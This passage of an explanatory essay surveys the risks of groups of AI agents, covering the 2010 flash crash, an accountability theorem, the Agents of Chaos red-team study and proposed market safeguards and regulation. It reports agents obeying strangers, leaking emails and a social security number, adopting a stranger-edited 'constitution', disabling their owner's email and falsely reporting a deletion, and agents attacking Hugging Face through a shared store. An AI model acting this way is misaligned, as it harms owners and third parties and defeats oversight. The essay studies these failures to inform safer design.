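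The rule that set the fund's sales at 9% of trading volume made the fall worse. At a volume of 30,000 contracts a minute, the fund's program would sell 2,700. If fast traders passed contracts among themselves until the volume doubled, the program would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had arrived.

The inquiry into the 2010 flash crash concluded that interactions between automated programs can quickly drain a market of buyers, and warned especially about large automated orders that ignore the price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) found few convincing explanations in the official account.

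Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading hadn't changed when prices fell. A supervisor who watched each of those traders for unusual behaviour would probably have seen nothing wrong. The fund's program also did what its owner had told it to. Trading programs of this kind mostly follow fixed rules, and learning systems would be harder to supervise because their responses can change. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that people need to set up safeguards in advance because they often can't oversee fast agents in real time.

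### Volume

OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days in July. A person who spent a minute on each would need 29 working weeks to review them.

Reading a sample of messages helps find common problems but not rare ones. If seven of the 70,000 messages reveal a plan to attack someone, a reviewer who reads a random 1% has only a 7% chance of seeing any of them. The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400.

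People can have another AI system do the reading, but it may make mistakes, as the investigators of the July incident found. Asking people to approve only the important actions also has limits. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a capable system could manipulate its human reviewers or send them more requests than they can check.

### Harm with no single author

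Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that some groups of people and AI systems leave no acceptable way to divide the blame. They require four things of any division:

- **Causation:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- **Foresight:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
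- **Substance:** at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem is about loops in which people and AI systems respond to one another. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. For each AI system, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the fraction of the time it acts in ways its supervisor wouldn't approve by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. Λ is the lowest of these products in the loop.

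In their model, nobody in the loop can predict certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* participants, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 100% whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

which is the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three, it is about 0.67.

| Loop of three | Λ | Most responsibility the participants can bear |
|---|---|---|
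| Hospital | 0.175 | 248% |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 114% |
| Trading firm with more independent agents | 0.700 | 90% |

In the last row, a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The values of Λ are illustrative. The researchers also simulated 3,000 random groups, but this checked only that their mathematics was consistent.

The theorem assumes that each AI system's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would want and what the system works out for itself. It also assumes that the loop settles into one stable state, so the theorem probably doesn't cover runaway spirals like the flash crash.

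The foresight requirement is the most doubtful. Under it, a doctor who knowingly takes a 30% risk of killing a patient could bear at most 30% of the responsibility, but a court might reasonably hold the doctor fully responsible. Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine and suggest assigning responsibility to groups, which their theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem is therefore a reason to change how people divide blame, but it doesn't show that nobody can be held to account.

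It also suggests designing such systems so that people review the AI's output but the AI doesn't adapt to their responses while the decision is being made. There is then no loop, so the problem doesn't arise, however independent the AI is. The drawback is that the AI can't use a reviewer's correction until the next decision.

### Tests of one agent at a time

Some failures occur only when agents interact. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another, Flux, in a shared chat. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what had happened but didn't step in. Flux recovered after about six minutes. Someone testing Flux alone would have had no reason to include a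 shared chat.

The experiment took place in February 2026 with six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers connected them to email, a chat service and file storage using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI assistants. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could run almost any command on it. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten serious security breaches.

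Many of the failures involved agents obeying people who weren't their owners. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A third researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" in a document he could edit. By changing the document, he got Ash to remove people from the chat server and try to make other agents shut down. Ash also sent a link to the document to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

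The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread a message that contained hidden instructions for other agents, and Ash refused to forge an email's sender. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, helped each other. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers and later warned Mira that a researcher was probing their files. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

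Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but their method was bad. They messaged the supposedly stolen chat account to ask whether it was genuine, then treated each other's agreement as evidence.

The owners mostly noticed failures that broke something they used. Ash's owner discovered that it had disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. Ash had reported the secret deleted, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. Doug and Mira kept adding to files about a stranger without telling their owner, who saw the effect because he was monitoring storage for the test. When Ash emailed a false accusation to its contacts, the recipients raised questions within minutes. One owner shut down Flux after mistaking a conversation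 for an endless loop, although a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. They gave strangers access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice, and most of the failures began with a person manipulating one agent. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the risks of weak access controls than about the risks of groups of agents, although the shared constitution case shows how one manipulated agent can expose another.

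### Testing groups before release

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose a way to test agents together:

1. **Choose a harm**, such as collusion or the spread of a false belief.
2. **Write down the conditions** that might produce it, including who sees which messages and in what order agents act.
3. **Run a group** under those conditions to see whether the harm appears.
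4. **Change the agents or the rules** to find out what prevents it.
5. **Compare the results** with what agents do in real use.

Changing how agents interact can reveal causes that a pass-or-fail test would miss. For example, if a false belief stops spreading when agents speak in random order, the original order helped it spread.

Testing every possible group would be impractical. If a platform hosts agents that run on five different models, there are 1,001 possible mixes for a group of ten. To be 95% confident that a given mix fails in less than 1% of runs, the platform needs 299 runs without a failure, or about 300,000 runs for all the mixes. Those runs cover only one task and one group size, and the naming-game experiments showed that size can change the outcome. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a rule for taking turns may work for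 a few agents but fail when many of them flood the channel.

Developers can save effort by focusing on mechanisms they already suspect, but they can't test their agents with a rival's unreleased agents. They also have to contain their tests, since the July attack on Hugging Face began during one.

### Identities and records

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in a shared market to have a cryptographic identity that others can check but can't forge. A registry would link each agent to a verified person or company, and link any agents it helped create to an owner too. The market would keep a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match its fingerprint, so investigators could detect tampering and trace a harm back through several agents.

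*Agents of Chaos* offers some evidence for checking identities. When a researcher adopted the display name of the owner of Ash, an AI agent, Ash detected that the user number was different and refused to help. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash didn't check the number and followed instructions to delete its memory files and give the researcher administrative access. An identity system therefore needs to run checks automatically instead of leaving them to each agent.

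Knowing who sent a message isn't enough to tell whether it is true. Ash sent the false accusation from its own account, after someone had impersonated its owner. Records that rely on agents' reports can also be wrong, as Ash's report about the deleted secret was. It is safer for the surrounding software to record what happened. But a full record would expose a great deal about people's private dealings, so someone has to decide who may read it.

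### Limits on who may communicate

If a company splits 1,200 agents into groups of ten that can't contact one another, the number of pairs that can interact falls from 719,400 to 5,400. A false belief or a harmful instruction then has fewer ways to spread. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a market into sections by type of work. An agent that runs code could reach one that reads private data only through a slower, monitored gateway.

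The July incident shows that blocking direct messages isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents used a shared software store instead. Ash's constitution was also a shared document. A company that wants to stop agents from communicating therefore has to control every place where one can leave something for another to find.

Separation also keeps agents from sharing useful knowledge, such as what Doug told Mira when Mira couldn't download a paper. The agents in Anthropic's groups had to pool facts to choose the right job candidate, which they couldn't have done if separated. Similarly, a market completely sealed off from the outside world would be safest, but agents have to affect that world to be useful.

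### Mixing models from different makers

Using models from several makers in a group gives only limited protection against shared mistakes, as the tests of AI judges showed. There is also less direct evidence about mixed groups doing ordinary work. Pierucci and colleagues treat the mix of models as something to vary in experiments, which is more cautious than assuming variety makes a group safe.

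Copies of one model don't always behave alike. When a researcher asked two AI agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira agreed, though both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Both agents, however, made the same mistake when they checked their owner's identity.

Adding a model can also add its maker's restrictions. Quinn, one of the agents running on Kimi K2.5, repeatedly stopped in the middle of answers about Hong Kong politics and censorship, with only the message "An unknown error occurred". A team that depended on Quinn for research could lose part of its work without learning why.

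### Rules and penalties on shared platforms

A platform can block or penalize an action instead of relying on agents to follow instructions. The best evidence for this approach is the experiment in which automatic fines reduced collusion much more than a written ban. Pierucci and colleagues cite the experiment in support of enforced rules, but some researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

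Lee and colleagues suggest other rules that a platform could enforce. It could cap how many appointments one user's agents may book, penalise misinformation, or audit agents as a group when they might be working together to get around a filter. In a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, it could delay showing the overall bets so that agents don't all copy the early ones. Lee and colleagues expect agents to look for ways around such rules. For example, a cap on each agent does little if a user can start a hundred more, so the cap would have to apply to the user.

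Another option, proposed in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), is to base an agent's economic powers on how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail, regardless of how capable it is. This addresses a weakness of ratings based on past work, because an agent may earn a high rating on easy jobs and then fail on a hard one. However, these tests would take time and money, and a clever agent might behave better in a test than at work.

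### Market safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose but don't test a controlled market for agents that combines many of these measures. They think general intelligence could emerge from a network of specialised agents before any single system has it, possibly without anyone recognising it. They don't expect any single safeguard to be enough, but hope that several layers will protect the market if they fail for different reasons.

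**Fees** would charge agents for the trouble they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% identical to existing entries would pay more than one that added something new. A small fee on every request could also discourage spam. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests in one run. At a tenth of a cent each, these would have cost $2,400, compared with 10 cents for an agent that made a hundred. But fees deter only agents that care about the cost, and they also fall on useful requests and on duplicates that may be useful, such as backups.

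With **deposits**, an agent would hand over money before taking on a high-risk job and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If cheating would earn $1,000 and the overseer catches it 10% of the time, the deposit has to be at least $10,000 to cancel out the expected gain. Small firms might not be able to afford that, and a mistaken overseer could punish an innocent agent. The overseer also becomes a target for manipulation.

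**Reputation** would let agents avoid others that have behaved badly. It needs protection against owners who replace an agent that has a bad reputation with a new one, and against false reports. For example, after Ash posted about its attempt to delete the secret, an agent outside the laboratory put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials, which it hadn't done.

Safety certificates would help careful agents compete. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so buyers who can't see the value of those checks may choose a less careful rival. A trusted certificate would let the safer agent charge more, but only if the tests behind it measured the risks buyers care about.

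**Circuit breakers** would slow or stop agents when activity passed a set limit, for example during a sudden rise in transactions. The practical evidence for them is stronger than for the other safeguards, since E-mini prices stabilised after the five-second trading pause in 2010. But many individual shares kept falling because the pause covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. WatersTechnology reports that the regulators wanted different markets to coordinate their limits better. A circuit breaker on one agent platform could similarly leave other platforms unprotected, and a limit set too low would keep interrupting legitimate work.

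The proposal also includes emergency limits on how fast the group's abilities can grow. All these safeguards depend on agents staying inside the market, where the operator can charge, record or stop them.

### One owner or many

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort agent systems by who can control them. The Australian government commissioned and published the work in August, but hasn't committed itself to acting on it. It describes three situations:

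- **One owner:** a company runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
- **Many owners with shared rules:** several organisations use a common platform under agreed rules, but none can control the whole system alone.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure, such as the internet, with no central authority.

If North, the coffee shop, uses three of its own agents to order beans, it can test them together, read their logs and limit their contact with each other. If it sends one to a marketplace, it needs the marketplace to keep common records and enforce penalties. If the agent deals with unknown agents on the open internet, North can still restrict what its own agent does, but checking the others requires identity standards that no single shop can create.

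Having one owner for all the agents makes control possible but doesn't ensure it. OpenAI ran all the agents that worked together in July but wasn't monitoring their reasoning. Once the agents attacked Hugging Face, a second company also had to find and stop them.

### What do current rules require?

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and assigns duties to "providers", which develop a system, and "deployers", which use it. Tibebu and Shemtaga think this approach works for most uses the law covers now, but may fail when very independent agents form loops with people. Even without such a loop, responsibility can be unclear if two companies' agents cause harm together and each company has met its own duties.

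*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* objects that the AI Act sets rules for developers but doesn't control what agents can do while running. The paper goes too far in calling such rules "advisory", since the Act is binding law. Still, a legal duty can't stop a fast-moving group of agents unless someone builds it into their software.

In 2026, Singapore published a framework for AI agents that recommends limiting risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The consulting firm KPMG's framework lists six principles, including reliability, accountability and security, and the World Economic Forum's framework stresses testing before release. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, all of them assume that good design can keep people accountable, and none gives a formal way to tell when a system has become too independent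 for that assumption to hold.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Several of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* fall in these areas, but Shapira and colleagues question whether current agents can support such standards. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell which to obey.

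It is also unclear who should be liable when something goes wrong. When Ash disabled its owner's email program, people could have blamed the person who asked, the owner who had set few limits, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues leave the question open. Competition law has a similar gap when pricing programs raise prices without an agreement.

Tomašev and colleagues propose legal rules for collective responsibility, along with insurance priced by risk. If companies on a shared platform were jointly liable for harm, each would have a reason to check the others' agents before dealing with them. But a careful company might then have to pay for a careless one, and insurers have little past data for estimating how often groups of agents fail.
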